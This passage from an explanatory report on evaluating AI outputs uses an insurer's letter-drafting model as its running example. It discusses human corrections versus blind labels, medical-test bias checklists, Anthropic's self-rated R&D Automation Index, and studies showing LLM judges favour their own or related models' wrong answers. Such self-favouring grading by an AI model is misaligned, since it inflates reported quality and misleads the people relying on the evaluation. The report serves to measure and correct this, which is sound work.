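The gain suggests that many of the biases were specific to individual judges, so the panel could offset them. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most judges, such as a preference for long answers, remains in the consensus, and that their method may reinforce it. The method may also make an unusually good judge slightly less accurate by pulling it towards the others. If most judges on the insurer's panel misread the same exclusion clause, the method would pull a correct judge towards the misreading.

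Written rubrics address a different problem, that graders may be looking for different things. Im's labellers agreed more often after they decided to judge "complied with the policy" by the state of things at the end of the conversation, even if the agent had corrected a mistake along the way. A rubric can also settle such questions for a judge model, and it lets people see which criterion an output failed. It does not supply knowledge that the grader lacks or remove self-preference. In Chen and colleagues' study, an LLM rated its own feedback more highly than the researchers did, although all used the same five criteria. A mistaken rubric can even make grading worse. If it misstates an exclusion, every grader who follows it will make the same error, and their agreement will make the grades look reliable.

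Giving the judge a reference answer lets it grade by comparison. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a few mathematics questions. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each question separately and was then given its own solution as a reference. The wrong answers had apparently misled it on questions it could solve.

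A judge's own solution helps only when it is right. Jin and colleagues found that when their vision models solved a question again, the new answer usually repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A reference answer from a reliable person would avoid this, but the insurer would have to pay for the human work the judge was meant to save. For the yes/no decisions, such a reference would make the judge unnecessary, since a program can compare two one-word answers. The reference would be more useful for the explanations, where a judge could check whether each one cites the same clause and facts as the reference.

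Even a correct reference may be too narrow or cover too little. In Im's study, the benchmark's own scoring, which relies on such a reference, failed 9 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct. A reference can also miss violations. Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), whom Im cites, found that 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to airline data violated the policy even though the final result matched the reference. At the insurer, a letter could likewise reach the right decision for a reason the policy does not support.

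### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

AI developers also use their own models to measure what those models do. In January 2026, for a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude grade its own work on a large scale by asking it questions about anonymized conversations, including how successful Claude had been in them.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, applies a similar approach to the company's own research. It is part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which aims to show the public how much AI contributes to building its successors. According to Mint, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Its scale, developed by the research organization Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does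 large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

By this measure, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, meaning that Claude "led" the work. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In February, the share at AL4 was below 1%.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The index measures how much of the work Claude did, so the most relevant error would be giving Claude too much credit. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most because more than 64% of the work was at AL3. If the rater had wrongly placed a tenth of that work at AL4, the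 index would be more than six points too high.

A constant tendency to give too much credit would distort the 26% figure more than the trend. It could not alone explain a rise from below 1% to 26%, unless the amount of work close to the boundary had also grown. A change in the rating model or in the records it read could also affect the trend.

Asking staff would provide a useful comparison, but their answers would also need checking. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the question wording and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

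Outside evaluators with access to internal records could test both kinds of evidence, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers cannot check how METR chose between them.

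## The view that human corrections are the best labels, and the stricter view that only blind labels count

Checking a judge model requires labels from people. The insurer already has them, because its staff correct drafts before letters go out, and each correction can serve as a label. Supporters of this practice consider corrections the best labels an organization can get. A stricter view, from the evaluation of medical tests, accepts a label only from someone who has not seen the model's output.

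### How a correction becomes a label

*Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025) describes how the company Anterior turns corrections into labels. Anterior's software reads medical records for US health insurers and answers questions from medical guidelines. One question was whether a patient had had a brain scan "suspicious for" multiple sclerosis. The model answered yes and cited a scan that was consistent with the disease. A reviewer marked the answer wrong and noted that the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis, whereas "suspicious" in this guideline refers to an unconfirmed one. Anterior combined this note with the model's answer to produce a reference answer, which consists of the question, the correct answer "no" and the reasoning. Engineers can then test later versions of the system on the same question.

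The insurer could keep a similar but fuller record for each letter.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's letter and the policy wording in force on the day of the loss |
| Draft | Yes. "Your policy covers this loss because a flood counts as storm damage." |
| Corrected version | No. "Your policy excludes this loss because a flood is not storm damage." |
| Reason | The policy defines storm damage as damage by wind or hail |
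| Kind of change | Error of substance |
| Severity | Critical, because the insurer would have paid a claim it does not owe |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 7, who saw the draft before deciding |

The input matters because the label applies to a later model only if that model is given the same letter and policy wording. The reviewer's identity lets the insurer check whether a reviewer tends to be lenient or severe, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found among raters. The insurer also needs to record the drafts that reviewers accept unchanged, because it can't calculate an error rate from a list of errors alone.

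The reviewer then has to separate corrections of errors from changes of taste. Replacing "commence" with "start" may improve a letter, but it does not show that the model was wrong. One workable test is whether the original wording would have misled the customer or broken a rule. The reviewer should apply the test while making the change, because anyone who sorts the changes later has to guess the reason by comparing the original and edited texts.

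Next, the insurer weights each error by severity, perhaps giving 1 point to an unclear phrase, 5 to a wrong clause number and 25 to a wrong decision. A model that makes 10 wrong decisions and writes 50 unclear phrases then gets 300 points. One that makes 2 wrong decisions and writes 150 unclear phrases gets 200, so it ranks higher even though it makes 152 errors and the first model makes only 60. With equal weights, the order would reverse. The weights express a judgement about harm, and the insurer should set them before it sees any results.

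The last step is the score. For the yes/no decisions, it is a simple share:

measured accuracy = decisions that reviewers left unchanged / decisions that they reviewed

The score is 80% if reviewers overturn exactly the 200 wrong decisions, and 86% if they overlook 60 of them. For the explanations, the insurer can report either the share with no substantive error or the average severity points per letter. Both depend on the reviewer's sorting and grading. A program can calculate a third figure, the edit rate, from the two texts alone.

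### Translation edit rate and HTER

The best-known edit rate comes from machine translation. Matthew Snover and colleagues introduced translation edit rate (TER) in 2006. It is the smallest number of edits that turn an output into a reference translation, divided by the length of the reference:

TER = number of edits / number of words in the reference

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words elsewhere. An output identical to the reference scores 0%, and lower scores are better.

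The reference is usually a translation that someone wrote independently, which is a problem because there are many good ways to say the same thing. Suppose a colleague who has not seen the draft explains the decision in the table as "We must decline, since flooding falls under the exclusions in section four". The draft and the corrected version each have 12 words, as this sentence does, but share none of its words. Both therefore need 12 edits and score 100%, even though only the corrected version is right.

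Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) deals with this by using a correction of the same output as the reference. An editor changes only what is needed to make the draft acceptable, and the program counts the edits:

- Draft: Your policy **covers** this loss because a flood **counts as** storm damage.
- Correction: Your policy **excludes** this loss because a flood **is not** storm damage.

The editor replaced three words and the correction has 12, so HTER is 3/12, or 25%. A draft that needed no changes would score 0%, however unusual its wording. But the reference now resembles the draft, which makes it biased for comparing the model with any other.

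### Why the amount of editing is not the number of errors

In the example, the model misread "storm damage", and the editor needed three edits to fix that one mistake. Changing a payment from "£1,000" to "£100" takes one edit and could matter far more to the customer than a rewritten paragraph. A reviewer who dislikes the tone of a correct explanation might replace half its words.

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 2,187 texts that ten language models wrote and 25 people experienced in editing such texts then revised. The editors were to correct facts, remove invented claims and improve the style, coherence and fluency. Two lead editors checked their work. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text, but the editors changed 70% on average.

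Some of that gap may come from the way the software counted changes. But the editors also reported that it was hard to stay within the recommended range, and that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing parts of it. Artemova and colleagues add that the core content stayed the same even in heavily edited texts, which suggests that much of the editing was to wording. Editors also cut the average summary from about 143 tokens (roughly words) to 98, and each deleted word counts as an edit, even if it was only unnecessary. Two language models that edited the same texts also changed more than their instructions allowed. GPT-4o averaged 60% and Llama 3.1 averaged 80%, although two of the three prompts set the same range of 20% to 40%.

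The instructions also let editors skip a text that needed no changes or too many, and the researchers discarded both kinds. Every draft left in the dataset therefore has edits, regardless of how many of the original drafts were fine. An insurer that saved only the letters its staff had changed would likewise lose the ones that needed no changes.

An edit rate can still help estimate how much work a model leaves for reviewers. For example, if HTER falls from 25% to 10% while the reviewers, instructions and mix of letters stay the same, staff probably have less to rewrite. To find out whether the model makes fewer mistakes, the insurer has to look at the reasons and severity grades in the records.

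### The case for corrections

Corrections come from the letters customers send, so the staff who correct drafts see new types of claim as they arrive. A model can do well on a test set compiled last year and still fail on a type of claim that has appeared since. Lovejoy makes this point about medical records, which vary so much that live use keeps producing cases no earlier test set included.

The labels are also cheap if the insurer would review the letters anyway. Lovejoy assumes, for illustration, that a clinician can review 100 decisions a day. At that rate, 1,000 letters take ten working days. The insurer is already paying for those days, so the only extra expense is the time staff spend recording a reason. But the saving depends on the review continuing. In Lovejoy's example, a company that reviews half of its decisions needs 5 clinicians for 1,000 decisions a day and 50 for 10,000.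 Fifty was more than Anterior's entire staff at the time. A company that grows this fast will stop reviewing most of its outputs, and the corrections will then cover only those it still reviews.

A correction also shows what is wrong. In the multiple sclerosis example, if a second reader had only answered "no", Anterior would have known that the reader and the model disagreed, but not which was mistaken. The reviewer's reason identified the misread word, "suspicious". A third person can check that reason against the guideline, and an engineer can add the word's definition to the model's instructions.

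Finally, a model that grades itself tends to repeat its own misreadings, whereas a trained reviewer has independent knowledge of the policy. Seeing the model's draft may even make the reviewer more accurate than labeling blind, because someone who reads a long policy alone can overlook an exclusion that the draft cites.

That last argument is the strongest one for using corrections to measure accuracy, but the example of reviewer B shows why it isn't enough. When a reviewer accepts a wrong decision, the label repeats the model's error, so the error counts as correct. This inflates the model's score even if the reviewer is right more often than a blind reader.

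A changed decision therefore deserves more trust than an accepted one. A reviewer who overturns a decision has gone against the answer on the screen and, if the record is complete, has explained why, whereas one who accepts it may have checked it carefully or barely looked. This makes corrections much more useful for identifying which errors a model makes than for estimating how many it makes.

Lovejoy reports that Anterior's automated reviews agreed with human reviews 94% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with each other 95% of the time. The written version of the talk does not describe the sample or how the rates were calculated. If the human reviewers all saw the model's answer first, some of their agreement could come from accepting that answer. The 95% would then be a poor guide to how often they would agree if they saw only the medical records.

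### The case for blind labels

Medical researchers call a test under study the index test and compare its results with those of a reference standard, such as a biopsy. At the insurer, the model is the index test and the labels are the reference standard. Researchers have long known two ways the index test can influence the reference standard.

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the index test forms part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* explains it with the example of a broken finger. Suppose researchers want to know whether a hand X-ray can predict which fractures need surgery, and they use the surgeon's decision to operate as the reference. The surgeon looked at the X-ray before deciding, so the X-ray is partly predicting its own effect on the decision. According to the paper,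 all three drug studies it examined used a police sobriety test as both the index test and the reference for impairment.

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that this bias makes a test look more accurate than it is. They also describe diagnostic review bias, in which the reference is a separate examination but the person who interprets it knows the result of the index test. A positive result may lead that person to search harder for signs of disease. Their example is a study that compared an ultrasound test with venography, a type of X-ray that shows the veins. The researchers did not say whether anyone had read the X-rays independently of the ultrasound results, so those results may have influenced the diagnoses.

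A correction is open to both biases. Any part of the model's answer that the reviewer leaves unchanged becomes part of the label, and the reviewer has read that answer before judging the letter. With free text, some of the draft nearly always remains. The edited texts in Beemo averaged 184 tokens, compared with 216 for the drafts and 153 for answers that people wrote to the same prompts without a draft. Length is a crude measure, but it suggests that editing a draft and writing an answer lead to different texts.

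A simple calculation shows the effect on the insurer's score. Suppose a reviewer decides every letter correctly when reading it independently, but accepts the draft without thinking on a random half of the letters. If the model's true accuracy is *m*, then

measured accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × *m*

A model that is right 80% of the time scores 90%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 95%. Both scores are too high, and a real improvement of ten points looks like five. The reviewer in this example makes no errors of judgement, so all of the distortion comes from counting the model's answers as the reviewer's.

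### What the medical guidance requires

Researchers who assess medical studies have turned these concerns into checklists. The original QUADAS checklist, which the University of Bristol publishes, has 14 questions. One is whether the index test was part of the reference standard. Two others are whether people interpreted each test's results without knowing the other's.

Its 2011 successor, *QUADAS-2*, keeps the questions about blinding and about whether the reference is likely to classify patients correctly, but drops the separate question about incorporation. Users may add their own questions. *QUADAS-3* came out in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it over the earlier versions.

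*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), another widely used standard, lists 30 items that researchers must report. Item 13b is whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to the results of the index test. A study can satisfy this item by stating that they did, so STARD requires researchers to disclose unblinded labels but doesn't forbid them. An insurer could follow it by adding one sentence to every accuracy figure: "The reviewers saw the model's decision before giving their own."

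The same concerns now appear in the assessment of medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* describes STARD-AI, an extension of STARD that emphasizes how researchers annotated their data. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction*, a review of AI systems that interpret heart ultrasound, used QUADAS-3 and considered risks including "label circularity."

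Published studies often fall short of the guidance. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the comparison test was also part of the reference standard. Only 2 of the 18 reports gave information about blinding.

Under the guidance, an unblinded reference can still be useful. Pavlou and colleagues discuss a study of imaging tests for blocked shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference was the surgeons' decision to replace the shunt, made after they had seen the images. Pavlou and colleagues consider this choice reasonable because no independent gold standard existed. That justification doesn't apply to the insurer's yes/no decisions, because someone can read the letter and the policy without seeing the draft.

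Blinding also matters more when the answer requires more judgement. The guidance for *QUADAS-2* says that the risk from unblinded readings of the index test depends on how subjective those readings are, and it allows users to drop that blinding question for an objective test. The same reasoning should apply to labels. A reviewer who sees the model's answer is unlikely to misjudge whether 3 March falls within a policy period that ended on 1 March. But the model's answer could easily sway the same reviewer on whether water from an overflowing drain is a "flood". The insurer could therefore accept corrections as labels for the dates but require blind labels for disputed exclusions.

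### A blind protocol with two annotators

Hiding the model's output removes its influence on the label, but a single blind reader still makes mistakes. A common remedy is to have two people label each item separately and a third settle their disagreements. The review of heart ultrasound systems used a version of this to assess its studies, with two reviewers who worked independently, discussed their differences and called in a third reviewer where necessary. For the insurer, the procedure could run as follows:

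1. Draw a random sample of letters, without regard to what the model decided.
2. Write instructions for difficult cases and have both annotators try them on a small batch. The guidance for *QUADAS-2* recommends a similar trial of its own checklist by at least two people, with changes if they agree poorly.
3. Give each annotator the letter and the policy. Hide the draft, the model's confidence and any passages it highlighted.
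4. Have both annotators record a decision, the clause it rests on and any doubt about whether the letter can be decided at all.
5. Send disagreements to an adjudicator, who must not see the model's decision either.
6. Fix the labels, and only then compare them with the model's decisions.

Details of the procedure can reveal the model's answer even when the draft is hidden. If the sample comes from a queue of letters the model marked for rejection, the annotators can guess its answer. The insurer should send a letter to adjudication only when the two annotators disagree. Sending back letters because the labels and the model disagree is discrepant analysis, which lets the model's answers influence the reference labels.

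Suppose the two annotators and the adjudicator are each right on 90% of letters and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 letters, the annotators agree on the right decision for 810 and on the wrong one for 10. They disagree on the other 180, and the adjudicator decides 162 of these correctly, so 97.2% of the final labels are right. The model, whose true accuracy is 80%, scores about 78% against these labels and 74% against one blind annotator's. But if a badly drafted clause misleads both annotators, they agree on the wrong answer and the adjudicator never sees the letter.

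The cost is considerable. At five minutes per reading, which is close to Lovejoy's 100 reviews a day, the arrangement takes this much time:

| | 1,000 letters | 200 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Two blind readings of each letter | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| Adjudication of the 18% in dispute | 15 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 182 hours | 36 hours |
| Cost at $20 an hour | about $3,600 | about $730 |

The Beemo editors earned $20 an hour on average, and people qualified to interpret insurance policies would probably cost more. Disputes can also be far more common than 18%, as they were when Im's two labellers judged compliance with a policy. This labelling is in addition to the normal review, because someone still has to correct the letters before they go out.

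Labeling a sample of 200 letters takes four fifths less work than labeling 1,000, but chance alone can then move the measured accuracy by about 5.5 points in either direction (a 95% margin), compared with about 2.5 points for the larger sample. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, a study of AI agents that operate phone apps, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had other AI agents label each step of 3,718 recorded runs. They then compared those labels with blinded experts' labels on a 10% sample, following a preregistered plan. The comparison estimates how often the two sets of labels agree, but does not correct any errors outside the sample.

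The explanations need a different method, because nobody can grade a text without seeing it. Before the annotators see the draft, they can list the clause and the facts that a correct explanation must include, and any statement that would make it wrong. Someone else then checks the model's explanation against the list. That person sees the output but doesn't have to decide what the right answer is. The annotators will not foresee every mistake, so it may still take a correction to reveal an invented fact that no list mentions.

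For the yes/no decisions, the insurer can also get a blind label and a correction from one reading. On a random sample of letters, its system would hide the draft until the reviewer had entered a decision, then show the draft for correction. Medical researchers use the order of examinations similarly. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of bladder tumours in which two radiologists interpreted CT images before the conventional examination, so they could not have known its result. The insurer's reviewers would have to read each sampled letter properly, which takes longer than approving a draft. With only one blind reader per letter, the insurer would also need to estimate that reader's accuracy to recover the true 80% from a measured 74%.

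## How much of a model's preference for its own answers is bias

Blind labels can also show whether a judge model favours its own outputs more than they deserve. The insurer's model passes 140 of its 200 wrong decisions when it grades itself, which may be because it favours its own work or because it cannot recognise the errors. If it favours its own work, an equally skilled judge from another developer would pass fewer of them. If it cannot recognise the errors, that other judge might pass just as many, and the insurer needs a more skilled judge.

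### The first findings

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, pairs of news summaries and asked which summary they preferred. They also tested whether the models could recognize their own summaries. The better a model was at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. If recognition causes the preference, removing the author's name from an output will not make the judge fair, because a model can still recognize its own wording.

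Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered another explanation the same year in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a word, given the words before it. (Models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) If a model assigns the four words of a sentence probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their product is 0.016 and the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. On this account, the insurer's model would also favour a rival's letter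 with similar phrasing, and might mark down a correct letter from an employee with an unusual style.

### Separating preference from merit

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Suppose the insurer's model and a rival write explanations for the same 1,000 letters, and the insurer's model chooses its own 700 times. Its judgement could be perfect if its explanations are better in 700 cases, or heavily biased if they are better in only 500. Early measures of self-preference could not distinguish good judgement from bias because they did not compare the model's choices with the quality of the answers.

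One solution is to use questions with checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Each model judged every pair in both orders, because judges can also favour an answer because of its position. For pairs with exactly one right answer, the researchers called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

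Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. On MATH500, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right in 96.6% of the pairs where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong when its rival is right. Suppose a model has the right answer in 95 of 100 pairs where only one answer is right. A judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either, would be right 95% of the time. A high share of legitimate preference therefore shows that the model writes good answers, but not that it judges them carefully. The 86% figure is better evidence of how it judges.

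Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used votes by three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the gold judgement of which of two answers was better. A judge's DBG score is the share of comparisons it awards to its own answers, minus the share the gold judgements award to them. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the gold judgements chose them 54.5% of the time. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, meaning it slightly underrated its own answers relative to the gold judgements.

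Chen, Wang and colleagues checked the gold judgements by having people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model got 66% of the wins in the gold judgements and 63% in the human ones. But the two sets of labels agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs (a kappa of about 0.43), so the gold judgements are better for estimating an overall win rate than for identifying which individual answers a judge wrongly preferred.

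The two studies' findings on model size also seem to conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

### A control for poor judging

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that both kinds of measure still mix bias with poor judging. If a question was too hard for a model to answer, the model may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. It will sometimes choose its own wrong answer even if it has no bias toward its own work.

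Their starting point is a formula that splits a judge's net bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is better. ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability it gives to its own answer when that answer is worse. The term before the minus sign measures how much the judge favors its own answers when they are worse, and the term after it measures how much the judge underrates them when they are better.

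Suppose the insurer's model wrote the better explanation for 600 of the 1,000 letters and chose its own for 520 of them. It also chose its own for 180 of the 400 letters where the rival's was better. LSP is then 87% and ILSP is 45%. Unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.45, or 18 points, and unrecognized merit is 80 letters in 1,000, or 8 points. The net bias is the difference, 10 points, because the model chose its own explanation 700 times but wrote the better one only 600 times.

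The DBG score measures this net figure, so it can be close to zero for a judge that wrongly prefers many of its own bad answers and wrongly rejects as many good ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP and compare it with a control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same question were also worse than that reference.
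3. Have the judge compare each of those answers with the reference.
4. Subtract the average probability that the judge gives to those answers from the probability it gave to its own.

Suppose the insurer's judge also prefers a third model's inferior explanations for 160 of the 400 letters, or 40%. It prefers its own inferior explanations for 180, or 45%. Only the 5-point difference counts as bias, and the control accounts for 160 of the 180 wrong choices, or 89%.

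Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, they report that the control explained 89.6% of measured self-preference. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task in their detailed results, the judge still had a statistically significant preference for its own inferior answers. In 21, the remaining preference was zero or negative.

The 89.6% matches the plain average for 50 of the combinations, leaving out the news summaries. It is not a share of individual votes, so a tiny model counts as much as a large one. The share explained by the control can also exceed 100% for a judge that preferred other models' bad answers to its own. Capping each combination at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

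Judges also vary widely around the average. Each cell of this table gives the judge's preference for its own wrong answers, then the preference that remained after subtracting the control.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% → −5.1 | 18.7% → −12.6 | 28.0% → −0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% → −3.8 | 65.4% → 23.3 | 38.7% → 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% → −1.5 | 53.9% → 2.8 | 50.1% → −0.4 |
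| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% → −2.8 | 60.0% → 12.9 | 25.8% → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% → 12.4 | 67.6% → 17.1 | 15.3% → 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% → 20.0 | 62.0% → 19.3 | 25.8% → 10.3 |

Between 31% and 40% of Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference remained after the control. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges kept a significant preference, compared with two on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that MMLU answers may contain persuasive styles that models learn in training. Small samples may also explain some of the difference. Judges got between 20 and 144 MATH500 questions wrong, so a preference could remain without reaching significance. Qwen2.5-7B's remaining preference of 9.4 points, based on 29 such questions, just missed significance.

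The control also helps resolve the dispute about model size. In the comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers about 50%, so it was choosing almost at random. When the opponent is much stronger, random choices give a weak model far more wins than the quality of its answers justifies, which explains the DBG score of 41.7. Qwen2.5-14B was a better judge but more biased. Its DBG score was only 2.1, yet it still preferred its own answers by 9.2 points after the control.

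With the control, the older result on news summaries no longer held. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles an average probability of 49%, and other models' inferior summaries 67%. However, this comparison used only 59 summaries, and the other models (Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B) were all newer than GPT-4, so their inferior summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

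### What the control can miss

The control matches answers by outcome, so it treats a narrow loss and a hopeless answer as equivalent. To check for this problem, Roytburg and colleagues compared the win rates of the judges' answers with those of the control models' answers. The correlation was 0.85, which suggests that the models were similar in ability overall, though individual answers could still differ in quality.

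They also ran a stricter version that used only control answers with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. This matters because a judge may accept its own wrong answer for three reasons:

- It cannot assess answers to that question.
- It repeats the misreading that produced the answer.
- It favours the text because it wrote it, or because the text is familiar.

The ordinary control removes only the effect of general difficulty. The stricter version uses wrong answers that match, so the judge's misreading should support both about equally, and any remaining preference is more likely to concern the text. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's remaining preference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points under the stricter version, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. These results do not show a consistent effect of repeated misreading, although Jin and colleagues found a large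 one in their vision models.

Roytburg and colleagues also argue from entropy, which measures how undecided a judge is and is highest when the judge gives both answers a probability of 50%. A judge that was undecided about its own wrong answers was usually just as undecided about other models' wrong answers (the correlation was 0.85). The researchers infer that the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the question rather than from who wrote the answer. But entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge prefers. If a judge gives its own answer 60% in one comparison and another model's answer 40% in a second, the entropy is the same in both, even though the judge favored only its own answer.

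Another weakness is that models produced some of the labels. Roytburg and colleagues could check answers against a key or run tests for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code. For general instructions, translation and truthfulness, they used the same three gold judges as Chen, Wang and colleagues, and for news summaries they used GPT-5. If these models undervalue a judge's answers because of their style, the judge will seem to prefer inferior answers when it is actually right. Equal labelling errors on the control answers would cancel this out, but nobody has shown that the errors are equal. Roytburg and colleagues themselves call for human labels.

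The wrong choices explained by the control can still harm the insurer. In the example, the judge wrongly chose its own explanation for 180 letters, and removing its bias would correct only 20 of those choices.

### Self-preference with a checklist

In all the studies so far, a judge chose between two answers. A judge can instead grade one answer at a time against a rubric of yes/no criteria, such as "cites the correct clause". This should reduce bias, because the judge doesn't compare its own answer with a competitor's.

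Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models in this way. They divided a judge's false pass rate on its own outputs by its average false pass rate on those of unrelated models:

self-preference ratio = false pass rate on own outputs / false pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for other models allows for a judge that is lenient towards everyone.

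On IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were between 1.03 and 1.15 and few were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, where judges had to predict whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests, eight of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own programs. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass on 128 (38%) of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models, which gives a ratio of 20.

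Despite that ratio, even 128 false passes could raise GPT-5's score by only 2.3 points, because its programs passed about 94% of the tests. The bias would matter more for deciding which programs to recheck, since more than a third of the failures would go unnoticed.

Roytburg's objection also applies to this ratio, because a strong model's remaining errors tend to be subtle, whereas a weak model's are often obvious. Pombal and colleagues found that better models' programs did fail mostly in ways that were harder to judge, so they repeated the comparison using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 when it was Qwen 3 235B, but these estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 209 and 247 shared failures. Test difficulty therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of the original ratio of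 20.

Results were milder on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by people to grade medical conversations. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and between 1.4 and 1.5 on criteria that both it and one of those two models had failed. It raised its own score by 4.6 points relative to how it treated other models. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points, but the two Llama 4 models were stricter with themselves than with others. The reference verdicts, however, came from a majority vote of five models, so this part of the study has the same weakness as the gold judgements.

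Pombal and colleagues also tested the two explanations from 2024 on nine open-weight models. If familiarity accounted for self-preference, then self-preference should disappear when all the outputs are familiar to the judge. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, which are the most familiar, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval, 1.03 on HealthBench and 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. Familiarity may therefore be enough to explain self-preference on IFEval and HealthBench, but not on LiveCodeBench.

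Recognition was a better predictor of the bias. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's outputs that it recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This does not prove that recognition causes the bias, because a judge may be more likely to claim a program as its own if it already thinks the program is correct.

### Favouring a relative

A judge can also favour outputs that it did not write. For example, Li, Sun and colleagues found in *Preference Leakage* (first released in 2025, published at ICLR 2026) that a judge favours models trained on data it generated.

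Suppose the insurer uses a large model to write 10,000 example letters, trains a small, cheap model on them, and then uses the large model to judge whether the small one is better than a competitor's. The small model has learned the large model's phrasing and perhaps its misreadings. A rule that no model may grade its own outputs would still allow this comparison, because the judge and the author are different models. The insurer would need to know where the training data came from, which developers often do not disclose.

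A model can also favor answers from other models in its family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly marked failed tests as passed about 12 times as often for its relative gpt-oss-120b as for unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because their training data is similar or because one learned from another's outputs.

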